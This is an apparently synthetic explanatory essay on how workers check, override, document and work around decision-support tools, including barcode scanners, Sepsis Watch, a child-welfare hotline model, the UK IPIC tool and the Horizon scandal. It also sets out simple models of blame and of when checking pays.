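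A doctor in the 2011 study went further and entered false information. He got an automatic reminder to record how he would treat a patient's smoking, but the menu did not include the drug he was about to prescribe. To dismiss the reminder, he clicked an option saying that the patient would get nicotine treatment elsewhere. He was following the advice to treat the patient, but the record would suggest that he had left the treatment to someone else. Four of the 54 staff ran into this kind of problem, where the software offered no accurate way to do what they wanted.

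The barcode scanners led to a more dangerous workaround. A nurse is supposed to scan the medicine and then the patient's wristband, and the system warns her if they don't match. Koppel and colleagues found that nurses had made extra copies of patients' barcodes and stuck them to doorjambs, supply cupboards and the scanners themselves. Some carried copies on belt rings or wore several on a sleeve. A nurse could scan a copy without waking the patient or dragging a large cart to the bed. But if she scanned the medicine and barcode copy for bed 4, then gave the medicine to the patient in bed 5, the system would still report a match because it hadn't checked the wristband of the patient receiving the medicine.

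Most of the 31 causes the researchers identified were practical, such as smudged barcodes, dead batteries, lost wireless connections and wristbands that patients had chewed. Nurses blamed a barcode that would not scan for about three-quarters of the medicine overrides that had a usable explanation. They chose these explanations themselves, and a nurse in a hurry might have picked this one even if the barcode worked. The makers later changed some hardware and software in response to the findings, so the details may not apply to current scanners.

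The conflict remains, though. In *I know I shouldn't but …*, Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025) describe an "inevitable tension" for nurses who work around electronic medication systems to be good nurses.

### Repairing the output before others see it

Sometimes a worker has to pass the tool's output to the person who acts on it. At Duke, rapid response nurses passed Sepsis Watch's risk scores to doctors in the emergency department. Telling a doctor that software has flagged a patient who may have sepsis is delicate for a nurse, because doctors normally make the diagnosis. In Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, Elish and Watkins found that the nurses did most of the work of making this acceptable by choosing how to present the scores, managing the feelings involved, and drawing on what they knew about the team's schedules.

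"Repair" here means that the nurses restored the working relationships and routines the tool had disrupted, not that they corrected its numbers. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes part of this work as creating new practices within existing workflows. Without this work, a correct score might have reached a doctor at a bad moment or in a way that made it easy to dismiss. Duke could have blamed the software for that communication failure or, when things went well, given it credit for the nurses' tact.

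The study covers one health system, and Elish had ties to it. She and members of Duke's own innovation institute co-wrote *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), an account of the tool's development. Those ties probably gave her unusually good access, but they are also a reason to want similar studies from hospitals less closely tied to the researchers.

When someone uses a chatbot to produce work, the colleague who receives it often has to correct it. Suppose an analyst sends a colleague an AI-written report that the analyst has barely read. The colleague finds that two figures disagree, looks up both and rewrites the page. The firm's AI statistics include the time the analyst saved but not the hour the colleague lost. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 38 per cent of US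 desk workers had received poor AI-generated work, known as "workslop". These workers estimated that dealing with it took 3.4 hours a month. They are unlikely to have recalled the hours accurately, and some may have blamed AI for bad work done without it.

The recipient may not know that AI was involved. Choudhuri and colleagues cite research showing that people who disclose their use of AI can seem less trustworthy and less competent. The sender therefore has a reason not to disclose it, even though a recipient who knew would have reason to check more carefully.

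### How an occasional check becomes a second system

One evening, Agnes finds that a patient just back from surgery is seriously unwell, although the software has given him a low score. After that, she makes it her own rule to check on every surgical patient, whatever the score. She mentions this at handover, and a few other nurses start doing the same.

Several people are now making the same visits and need to know who has seen which patients, so someone pins a sheet to the wall. Before long the night shift uses it to plan their rounds, and a doctor asks to see it every morning. Agnes could have dropped her private rule whenever she liked, but if she stops filling in the sheet, the night nurses won't know which patients she has seen. The ward now has a second, unplanned system for spotting patients who are getting worse.

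None of the five studies follows a workflow through all these stages, but together they document every stage. Hotline staff remembered cases where the score had gone wrong. Some involved separated parents who repeatedly reported each other, which could raise the score without any new danger to the child. Staff learned from such cases that a long string of reports may reflect a quarrel more than risk, and they passed rules like this around the office. The colonoscopy spreadsheet had reached the last stage, since a doctor and a physician assistant both used it.

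Some parallel workflows begin for reasons other than an error. The reminder notebook began because the clinic was doing badly on national quality measures, which depended on completing the reminders. It often helped the clinic complete a reminder before the electronic system recorded it as late. This would have made the official system look better than it was and the notebook harder to give up.

Shared rules can also be wrong or go out of date. Hotline staff believed that a family's use of public welfare raised its score, but the model had stopped using welfare records in November 2018. They were right that adding parents or alleged abusers to a case tended to raise the score, but adding children tended to lower it. A new employee who learns such a rule from a colleague doesn't see the original evidence.

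Some of their suspicions may also have been right about the scores but misleading about the tool's effect. Several workers thought the model rated families from disadvantaged racial groups as riskier. In a 2026 paper, Rittenhouse reports that introducing the tool reduced the gap between Black and white children, both in decisions to investigate and in removals from home. The two claims are compatible, because a model could give Black families higher scores on average and still lead to a smaller gap than staff produced without it. Checking one score at a time could not reveal this effect.

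Staff can get out of the habit of checking a tool. Hotline staff could send comments about doubtful scores to the people who maintained the model, but some said the replies only explained why the score was right. They told Kawakami and colleagues that they now discussed the model's behaviour critically with each other less often than before, and thought they had become less likely to disagree with it. They did not necessarily trust it more, and some had given up on improving it.

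### How many people check?

Field studies can show that a practice exists, but they are poor at showing how common it is. At the hotline, researchers saw screeners run the model for only seven recommendations and supervisors use it for 14 decisions. Staff who know they are being watched may also behave more carefully or hide a shortcut. In *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, researchers saw staff make notes on paper once but heard about it 12 times in interviews.

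Computer logs cover far more cases, but they miss workarounds that look like correct use. At the four hospitals whose scanner logs Koppel and colleagues analysed, nurses overrode the system for 10.3 per cent of medicines, which suggests that nearly nine in ten went through normally. But a nurse who scanned a copied barcode from her belt did not need an override, so the logs would count her scan as normal.

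Surveys suggest that many AI users skip checks. In a global survey led by the University of Melbourne, 66 per cent of employees who use AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. This is important evidence that hidden checking is not universal, but the figure counts anyone who has ever skipped a check, so it doesn't show how often people do so.

Suppose every employee checks 95 per cent of the AI's answers and skips the rest at random. After 20 answers, the share who have relied on at least one unchecked answer is:

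1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A workforce that checks 19 answers out of 20 would produce almost the same figure as the survey. A workforce in which two-thirds of people never check anything would also produce a figure of about 66 per cent. We can't tell from the survey result alone which is closer to the truth, and employers would need to respond very differently to each.

*Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Of those who reported problems such as unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5 per cent said they verified output, as did 80.8 per cent of the others. This finding and the Melbourne-led survey's finding that most people had relied on AI without checking could both be true, because the surveys asked different questions. Someone who checks only some answers can count as verifying in *Alignment Debt* and as having relied on AI without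 checking in the Melbourne-led survey, so the same employee could be in both majorities.

People may also exaggerate how carefully they check, and the respondents in Kenya and Nigeria were AI users in general, not employees required to use AI. To learn how much checking goes on, a survey would have to ask about a recent, specific piece of work, such as the last AI answer a person used and what they did before using it. Even then, comparing the replies with logs would help.

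### Who checks and who doesn't?

Neither experience nor scepticism about AI explained why some radiologists examined its output more critically than others. Lebovitz and colleagues found that senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways and had similar attitudes to adopting AI. All three tools came with impressive performance figures and no explanation of their results. Yet the lung specialists examined the AI's results and often used them, while the other two groups mostly didn't.

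The work itself seems to have mattered more. A lung scan can contain hundreds of small white circles, most of them normal tissue, and a nodule may hide behind a rib, so lung specialists often worried that they had missed one. They could also go back to a detailed set of images to investigate a spot the AI had marked. They therefore had both a reason to care about the AI's result and a way to test it. A radiologist who is fairly sure of the answer has less reason to spend time on a result that comes without an explanation.

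Uncertainty had a different effect at the hotline. Supervisors and some screeners said they used the score mainly for cases they were unsure about. One described running the model on "something iffy", seeing a high score and feeling certain that the case needed investigation. An independent check would be most useful in such cases, but the score came without reasons. Staff could use it to settle their doubts, but they couldn't examine its basis to see whether it was right.

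Time pressure affects how much people check too, as the attention experiments would predict. One screener reported usually following the score more "if you're in a hurry". People who have encountered errors also seem to check somewhat more. In the survey in Kenya and Nigeria, the number of sources people consulted was weakly correlated (about 0.15) with how many kinds of problem they had had with AI.

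A tool can reduce one kind of checking while creating another. Some nurses stopped comparing medicine labels with the patient's list because they expected the scanner to sound an alarm if anything was wrong. Others put copied barcodes on the doorframe to get around the scanner. A nurse could easily do both on the same shift, and then neither she nor the scanner would have checked that the right patient was getting the right medicine.

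## How do blame and record-keeping shape what people do with a recommendation?

A worker who worries about blame can have good reason to follow advice he doesn't believe. Colin pages the doctor for every alert, although he knows that about eight in ten are false. He may be protecting himself. If an alert is false, the doctor makes a wasted trip, but the log shows that Colin did what the software recommended. If he dismisses an alert and the patient dies, the log shows that he ignored a correct warning.

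### Four outcomes and the blame for each

| | The recommendation was right | The recommendation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The worker followed it** | A good result, for which the tool may get the credit | A wrong acceptance. The worker can point to the tool and may share the blame with it |
| **The worker overrode it** | A wrong override. The log shows that the worker rejected correct advice | A good result, but often nobody notices what the worker prevented |

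Suppose a worker thinks there is a probability *p* that the recommendation is wrong. Let *A* be the blame for a wrong acceptance and *O* the blame for a wrong override. Then:

expected blame for following = *p* × *A*

expected blame for overriding = (1 − *p*) × *O*

Overriding a recommendation is safer for the worker only if *p* is greater than *O* ÷ (*A* + *O*), where *p* is the worker's estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *O* is the blame for a wrong override and *A* is the blame for a wrong acceptance. If both mistakes bring equal blame, the threshold is 50 per cent, and a self-protecting worker does what seems more likely to be right. If a wrong override brings nine times as much blame as a wrong acceptance, the threshold is 90 per cent. Colin is only 80 per cent sure that a typical alert is false, so he pages the doctor.

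That isn't necessarily bad for patients, because missing someone who is deteriorating usually does more harm than wasting a doctor's time. It becomes a problem when blame is out of proportion to harm. Say that dismissing a true alert does only three times as much harm on average as a wasted page, since the nurses would soon notice most of these patients anyway. Harm is then lowest if Colin dismisses alerts that are more than 75 per cent likely to be false. If he can't look at the patient, he should therefore dismiss an alert that is 80 per cent likely to be false, even though that is still the riskier choice for him.

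A high threshold also makes checking less worthwhile. If Colin visits the patient and is then 85 per cent sure that the alert is false, he will page the doctor anyway. The visit can change what he does only if it makes him more than 90 per cent sure.

Blame also depends on whether anyone notices the mistake. Suppose the doctors complain about every false page, but managers trace only one in ten missed patients back to a dismissed alert. If a complaint counts as one unit of blame, following an alert now brings an average of 0.8 units (0.8 × 1) and dismissing it brings 0.18 (0.2 × 9 × 0.1). A nurse trying to avoid blame would dismiss every alert, as Ruth does. Ruth and Colin could therefore have the same opinion of the software and the same wish to avoid blame, and differ only in which mistake they expect someone to notice.

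An employer can make blame fall more evenly on accepting and overriding recommendations by reviewing both. It can also judge an override by what the worker knew at the time, so that a nurse who examined the patient and reasonably but wrongly overrode an alert is in no more trouble than one who followed a wrong alert.

Few nurses make these calculations, and most care about their patients as well as their jobs, so the model predicts the direction of their behaviour, not exactly what they will do. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* makes the related argument that deference comes partly from scarce time, productivity targets and pressure from superiors, not only from cognitive bias. The Washington subway controller who would not "put my job on the line" is a real example.

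### How jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI

The model assumes that people blame a wrong override more than a wrong acceptance. Bernstein and colleagues tested something close to this in 2025 with mock jurors, who read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The jurors sided with the patient more often if an AI system had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. For the brain bleed, roughly three-quarters sided with the patient when the AI had flagged it, compared with half when the AI had missed it.

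The extra blame is partly fair, because a radiologist who dismisses a warning had a better chance to catch the problem than one who never got a warning. How much a warning should count depends on how often the system gives false ones, and the jurors seem to have understood this. When the researchers told them that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, the extra blame largely disappeared in the brain-bleed case, although this made less difference in the cancer case.

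The participants read a short description, whereas a real jury hears experts from both sides and has to reach a verdict together. The study also covers only missed abnormalities, so it doesn't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false flag and sent a healthy patient for a biopsy. Still, the findings give radiologists a reason to order more tests whenever the AI flags something, even if they are fairly sure nothing is there. They also suggest that a hospital that knows its tool's false-alarm rate could help defend its staff by publishing that rate.

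### Does accountability make people check?

Blame can distort decisions, but expecting to explain their decisions can also make people more careful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 with 181 participants, who did a simulated flying task using a fallible automated aid. Those held accountable for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors and checked the aid more, while those held accountable for their speed did not improve.

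The usual explanation is that people think harder when they expect to justify themselves. But telling people they will answer for their accuracy also tells them that accuracy is the goal, and that alone may have made them try harder. The result for speed fits both explanations. To separate them, researchers would need another group that had the same goal but did not expect to explain anything. If a clear goal is enough, employers can get the extra checking without making anyone afraid.

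What staff are held accountable for seems to matter a great deal. The hospital's monthly figures show whether nurses answered their alerts, not whether they were right, which is closer to accountability for speed.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation, and noted that nobody knew how long the effects of accountability last. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers held accountable.

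Professionals may respond differently. Mosier and colleagues also tried to make some of their airline pilots feel accountable, but this had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who already felt personally accountable for how they worked with the automation did check it more and make fewer errors. The researchers noticed that pattern only afterwards, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to say they feel accountable. The instruction may have added little because airline pilots already know they are responsible for their passengers' lives.

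The experiment by Wilkins also raises doubt about how accountability affects behaviour. Forty participants played a simulation with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed in how many resources they shared and in their scores, but not significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Expecting an interview may have changed participants' behaviour without making them prepare a justification, or the single question about preparedness may have been a poor measure.

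Research on accountability between people may help explain why it can fail. Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability helps most when people know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves, and do not know the audience. This is probably because someone who knows what the audience wants can just provide it. Colin knows that his manager queries every dismissal, so he can satisfy his manager by clicking "escalate" without thinking about the patient.

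### A reason for rejecting, but none for accepting

Employers can influence decisions through paperwork even if they never punish anyone. The UK Home Office uses the Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool to recommend people for immigration decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International, a campaign group, spent a year seeking information about the tool under freedom of information law. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain a rejected recommendation but not an accepted one, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International asks what would stop officials with targets and backlogs from rubber-stamping the recommendations.

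According to the Home Office's *IPIC* (2023), a user guide for reporting and offender management teams, an official who rejects a recommendation has to tick at least one reason from a list. The official has to write an explanation only if none of the listed reasons fits. Otherwise, the guide calls further detail "desirable", and the form marks the box as optional. Putting a case on hold also requires a reason. Accepting a case does not, but the official then has to book the action in a separate case system, so accepting may not be less work overall.

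The guide also tells staff to review the person's records in both IPIC and the main case system before making any decision. One more tick hardly matters to an official who does this. It matters more to one who skips the review, because someone who has read nothing can accept a recommendation without making anything up but cannot honestly give a reason for rejecting it.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, quotes the Home Office as saying that IPIC "provides recommendations only" and that there are no targets for how many recommendations staff accept or reject. An acceptance target would certainly be worse, but staff could still accept recommendations without reading the files when there is no target. A high acceptance rate wouldn't show that they do this, because the recommendations might mostly be sound. To find out, independent reviewers would need to examine a sample of accepted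 cases and count how many recommendations staff should have rejected.

Privacy International argues in its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, filed with the regulator on 18 August 2025, that "design nudges" like these encourage staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The group's account of the complaint gives no outcome. The guide dates from November 2023, and the form may have changed since, but in October 2026 Chiusi (2026) still listed IPIC in *Automated Discrimination* among the tools that the immigration system was trialling or using.

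### Looking too dependent on AI

Workers can also lose standing by agreeing with a tool too often. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 US freelancers on Upwork to sort images into categories. They gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. The job paid $10, and the best-rated 30 per cent would be offered it again for $20.

A personnel specialist rated the workers after seeing how accurate their final answers were and, for some workers, how often they had changed an answer to match the AI. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the ratings were supposed to depend only on how accurate each person was likely to be at the same AI-assisted task.

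| | AI use hidden | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed to match the AI | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose AI use was visible gave up some accuracy to look less dependent on the AI, even though the specialist had been asked to reward only accuracy. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers did not get better at choosing when to follow the AI. Telling them that the specialist had heard about their strong track record made no difference.

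Their fears had some basis. Almog later had returning workers rate one another, and each rater's pay depended on the accuracy of the partner they ended up with. On average, they marked a person down slightly more for adopting three extra AI recommendations than for one wrong answer. The workers seem to have particularly feared looking unsure of themselves. When their public feedback was going to reveal their AI use, the share who asked to be praised in it for confidence in their own judgement more than doubled.

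The task was short and the evaluators were strangers, so the effect could be smaller among colleagues who know each other's work, or larger in jobs where accuracy is harder to measure. Almog describes three other studies from 2025 with similar findings. In one, doctors rated colleagues who relied on generative AI as having weaker clinical skills. Another found workplace penalties for AI users, and in the third, people answering a university survey under-reported their own AI use.

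This seems to contradict the finding about jurors, who were harsher on a radiologist who disagreed with the AI. The difference may lie in when people judge. A colleague who always agrees with the AI looks lazy or timid before anyone knows the result, but one who disagreed with it looks reckless after a disaster. A radiologist who worries about both could agree with the AI whenever a mistake might lead to a lawsuit, and disagree now and then when little is at stake. Those occasional disagreements would reassure a manager who tracks override rates to detect rubber-stamping.

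Usage quotas may add to the confusion. If the company rewards visible AI use but colleagues look down on it, staff have a reason to send filler queries to meet the quota and to hide the AI's part in important work.

### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can end up taking the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The operator usually has formal responsibility for the outcome but little practical control over it. Elish, the anthropologist who co-wrote the Sepsis Watch study, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

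One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes, but blaming only them leaves out the sensors, the training and a design that handed over control at such a difficult moment.

Operators are sometimes really at fault, and the term could become an excuse for anyone who was near a machine when something went wrong. Applying it fairly means asking whether the person could have known the system was wrong and had the time and authority to act. If Colin could have looked at the patient, he could have known, so he deserves some blame for not looking. He deserves less if the hospital gave him no time to look.

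Blame does not always fall on the people closest to an accident. After the Washington subway accident, the official investigators mainly criticised management, not the controllers. They had the power to obtain documents and no stake in protecting the transit authority. An internal inquiry at a hospital may lack that power and independence.

Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that decision support can weaken a user's sense of responsibility. If so, workers may feel less responsible for a decision than outsiders later consider them. An official who clicks "accept" on an IPIC recommendation may feel that the system made the decision, while the Home Office's position is that staff make it.

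### Horizon

The British Post Office's Horizon scandal is an extreme case of blaming users for a system's errors. Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, was not AI and made no recommendations, but the sub-postmasters who ran local branches had to use it, and it calculated how much money they should have. From 1999, software faults sometimes made money appear to be missing. The Post Office generally treated the figures as correct, demanded that sub-postmasters make up the difference, and prosecuted many of them. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data.

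Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. He concluded that the Post Office had "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", although some employees knew, or should have known, that it was not. He also reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

The sub-postmasters had no safe choice, even if they accepted Horizon's figures. Horizon had no button for disputing a shortfall, as the High Court noted in 2019. To start a new accounting period, a sub-postmaster had to pay the money or accept it as a debt, and could then raise a dispute only by phone. People who paid lost their savings, and those who refused could lose their branch. To open the next morning, some entered false cash figures that made the accounts balance, and the Post Office prosecuted them for false accounting.

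Some sub-postmasters kept their own evidence. Alan Bates, who ran a branch in North Wales, traced most of an early shortfall to duplicated entries. He refused to pay the remainder, and the Post Office ended his contract in 2003. Lee Castleton, in Bridlington, repeatedly rang the helpline about losses he could not explain. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. In 2007 the High Court found against him, partly because he had signed the accounts and so had to prove them wrong. The legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him.

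Castleton could show that he had complained but not what was happening inside the software, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. The Post Office also told many sub-postmasters that nobody else was having problems, which made each person's records look like excuses. Those records became much more persuasive after Bates and others brought hundreds of sub-postmasters together to sue. In 2019 the court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of convictions.

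Most employers who impose decision-support tools do not prosecute their staff, so the Horizon case is weak evidence of how often compulsory tools cause harm on this scale. It does show that keeping a private record gives staff limited protection if their employer controls the official record and refuses to doubt it.

### Notes for the next shift and notes for an inquiry

After seeing the patient in bed 9, Agnes might write: "Confused since 2 a.m. Score low, but no new bloods since yesterday. Look again at 6." The next nurse learns from this what is wrong, why the software may have missed it and what to do. Or Agnes might write: "Alert reviewed. Patient assessed. No concerns at this time." That would be useful if somebody later asked whether she had done her job, but the next nurse would learn almost nothing from it.

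A worker who expects an investigation has reason to write defensive notes. If she writes "I think the alert is false, but I'm not sure", she is being honest, and a colleague who reads it would know to keep an eye on the patient. But a lawyer could quote it as proof that she had doubts and did nothing. Defensive notes therefore tend to leave out uncertainty, which is often what the next person most needs to know.

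Override menus encourage the same habit, as when the doctors entered "Will monitor" to dismiss medicine alerts. The listed reasons on the IPIC form may be more informative, but if officials never add the optional detail, the Home Office will struggle to tell a mistaken recommendation from a mistaken rejection. In both cases, the employer has a recorded reason for every rejection but may still not know how to improve the tool.

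The two purposes do not always conflict. Fujitsu's support staff kept logs of known Horizon faults so that colleagues would recognise them if they recurred. In the 2019 case, those logs became some of the strongest evidence against the system, largely because the staff who wrote them were trying to fix faults and not to defend themselves. Agnes's note about bed 9 could likewise protect her better than "No concerns at this time", since it records what she saw and why she acted. But it will only protect her if whoever investigates is willing to believe that the software was wrong.

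## Do informal checks catch errors, and when are they worth their cost?

Agnes visits every surgical patient whatever score the software gives, and most of those visits turn up nothing new. Whether her rule is worth the time depends on how often the software is wrong about such patients, how likely she is to notice, and how much harm a missed error would do. The researchers who watched hotline staff, radiologists and nurses check their tools described the checks but did not measure what share of errors the checks caught. Most of the figures on error detection come from simulations and from double checks that employers require.

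### When does a check pay?

Let *p* be the probability that the tool's output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches the error, *L* the loss that catching it prevents, and *c* the cost of the check. On average, a check pays when:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose software summarises case files for welfare caseworkers and gets one summary in ten wrong. Each error that slips through adds an hour of work later, and checking a summary takes three minutes. A caseworker who catches 70 per cent of errors avoids an average of 4.2 minutes of later work per check (0.1 × 0.7 × 60), so checking saves time overall. A colleague who catches only 40 per cent avoids 2.4 minutes per check, and would spend less time accepting every summary than checking them all.

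The colleague could also check only some of the summaries. Suppose a fifth of them concern families with several open cases, and the software gets 30 per cent of those wrong but only 5 per cent of the rest. Checking one of these summaries then saves her 7.2 minutes on average, compared with 1.2 minutes for any other. Agnes does much the same when she singles out surgical patients.

But reviewers can check selectively only if they have some sign of which outputs are doubtful. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which concerns AI in regulated firms, describes tests in which reviewers had to check everything to be safe when the tool did not indicate its confidence. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, they could limit their checks to 49 per cent of the output.

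A check does harm if it leads someone to overturn output that was right. If this happens with a fraction *f* of correct outputs, and each such mistake costs *M*, a check pays when:

*p* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M* > *c*

Nine summaries in ten are correct, so even a small *f* matters. If spoiling a correct summary also wastes an hour, the better caseworker's checks take more time than they save once she spoils more than about 2 per cent of the correct ones.

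Catch rates can be well below 70 per cent. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026), a newsletter article, describes a study by researchers from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people judged an AI's answers on facts, bias and unsafe actions. People working alone caught 36.7 per cent of the mistakes. They must also have rejected some correct answers, because people with an AI assistant judged those more accurately. At that catch rate, a three-minute check on the caseworkers' summaries would save only 2.2 minutes. Caseworkers might do better, though, because comparing a date with a case file is probably easier than deciding whether an answer is biased.

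### How long should a person keep looking?

The rule above treats a check as a fixed task, but a person can look for one minute or twenty. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates the best length for a check, assuming that each further minute has the same chance of exposing an error that is still there. In the example, an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to fix, and ten hours to sort out if it is missed. Checking is then a waste of time if fewer than about 0.85 per cent of drafts contain an error (5 ÷ (600 − 10)).

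If the tool is worse than that, an ideal checker spends just long enough on each draft to keep the share that goes out with an error at 0.85 per cent. A better tool therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate, until it is so good that the ideal checker stops checking.

The model also estimates the time lost by misjudging how often the tool makes errors. A person who thinks it makes a tenth as many errors as it does can save about 12 minutes of checking per draft, but the extra errors bring the total loss to 33.5 minutes. A person who thinks it makes ten times as many errors as it does loses only about seven minutes. On these assumptions, too much distrust wastes less time than too much trust, provided that the person responds by checking more. This does not apply to Ruth, who responds to her distrust by not looking at all.

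People may also become worse at finding errors as errors become rarer. In *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026, republished by the Kansas Press Association), Karen Feigh, a Georgia Tech engineer who studies decision support, compares the problem to airport security. Screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones because they easily conclude that a rare threat is absent. If the same happens with AI errors, *d* in the rule falls along with *p*, so the value of checking drops faster than the error rate.

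Deciding that a tool no longer needs checking takes a lot of evidence. To be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 0.85 per cent, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. A worker who stops checking after a week without errors has probably checked far fewer.

### Why similar workers behave differently

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and accept the result, or give it to an AI and check the result. The worker weighs the chance of success against the effort. In the model, two people with almost the same ability to catch errors can work in completely different ways.

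In a simplified example with invented figures, a caseworker takes five minutes to write each summary by hand and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. The software takes none of her time but gets 10 per cent wrong, and checking each of its summaries takes her three minutes. She loses 60 minutes to each error that slips through, and her employer loses 240 because it also has to deal with appeals and complaints.

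| How she works | Summaries that go out wrong | Average cost to her, in minutes | Average cost to her employer, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1% | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Software, with checks that catch 60% of errors | 4% | 5.4 | 12.6 |
| Software, with checks that catch 55% of errors | 4.5% | 5.7 | 13.8 |
| Software, unchecked | 10% | 6.0 | 24.0 |

A caseworker who catches 55 per cent of errors does best for herself by writing every summary by hand, while one who catches 60 per cent does best for herself by using the software for all of them. The slightly better checker therefore sends out four times as many wrong summaries as the other, and her employer would have been better off if she had never started using the software.

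The switch is abrupt because each summary she hands over brings the same small gain or loss, so if one is worth handing over, they all are. Real tasks vary, so most people would probably switch for some tasks before others. When Huang and his colleagues added a penalty that grew as the worker delegated more, the change became more gradual.

A mandate officially rules out writing by hand, the first row of the table. A third caseworker might catch only 45 per cent of errors. She would lose an average of 6.3 minutes per summary by checking the software's work and 6.0 by accepting it, so once she can no longer write by hand, she accepts everything. Her error rate rises from 1 to 10 per cent, although she is neither lazy nor mistaken about the software. She could also keep writing by hand and open the software only for show, which is one way a parallel workflow could begin. She would lose the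 least time this way if the pretence took less than about 24 seconds per summary.

The table also shows why workers may check less than their employer wants. Errors hurt the employer more than the worker, while the effort of checking falls more on the worker. In one of the model's illustrations, the difference between success and failure is worth 26 units to the employer and 14 to the worker, but the employer gives the worker's effort only 30 per cent of the weight the worker does. Relative to effort, getting the task right therefore matters about six times as much to the employer. A more capable AI can even make things worse, because people who are poor at checking may hand over work they used to do well.

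This is a theory of how rational people would behave, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it covers one worker at one moment and leaves out learning and loss of skill. They also show how one could fit it to data, using 38 cases that a clinician diagnosed both with and without AI. Working alone, the clinician agreed with experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7 per cent of cases. The figure was 39.5 per cent for the clinician with the AI and 36.8 per cent for the AI alone. With the AI, the clinician took about a third less time. From these results, Huang and colleagues infer that the clinician caught about 9 per cent of the AI's errors.

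That 9 per cent figure is very fragile. The percentages correspond to 17, 15 and 14 cases, so it depends on a one-case difference between the AI alone and the clinician with the AI. The clinician might have corrected several of the AI's errors and changed nearly as many of its correct answers to wrong ones.

### Are two checkers better than one?

If one person misses 20 per cent of errors, two people checking independently should together miss only 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). But people who share a task often put in less effort, which psychologists call social loafing. If each person relaxes until they miss 45 per cent, the pair misses about 20 per cent (0.45 × 0.45), so the employer pays two people for the same result as one careful person.

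In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested this with 36 people, nearly all students, in a simulated chemical plant control room. Participants ordered chemicals and changed coolant while monitoring an automated system that assessed the plant's reaction chambers 144 times. To verify an assessment, they had to open two readings. Some participants worked alone. The researchers told the others that the person at the next desk was checking the same system and that only the team's result would count.

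People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 assessments on average, compared with 85 for each person in a pair. Together, each pair covered 125 on average, not significantly more than one person working alone. If each member had checked as many as a person working alone, and they had chosen what to check independently, the pair would have covered about 137.

The experiment had only about nine pairs, so it may have missed a small advantage to working in pairs. The automation never failed, so the experiment measured checking rather than errors caught. Cymek's follow-up, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), included failures. People who shared the task found 25 per cent fewer of them than people working alone, and a pair's combined result was again no better than one person's.

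In the follow-up, some other pairs expected feedback on their individual performance. Each member checked about as much as people working alone, and these pairs did find more failures than one person. The problem therefore seems to be mainly that nobody can tell who did the checking, and less that people work in pairs.

Earlier experiments on flying tasks fit this pattern. Skitka and Mosier ordered students to verify an aid's instructions, some working alone and others in two-person crews. The crews missed as many events and followed as many wrong instructions as the students working alone. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found much the same with professional pilots in 2001.

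One advantage of an unofficial check is that people who don't know about it can't rely on it. While Agnes kept her list to herself, the other nurses had no reason to look less carefully at surgical patients. Once the sheet is on the wall, a nurse who sees that Agnes has visited bed 12 may skip it, and a doctor who reads the sheet every morning may assume that someone has seen every patient on it.

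### Does it matter who sees the answer first?

A second check is also less useful if the person doing it already knows what the first person found. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the doses. For 92.5 per cent of these doses, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the calculated dose. Only 1 per cent received an independent check.

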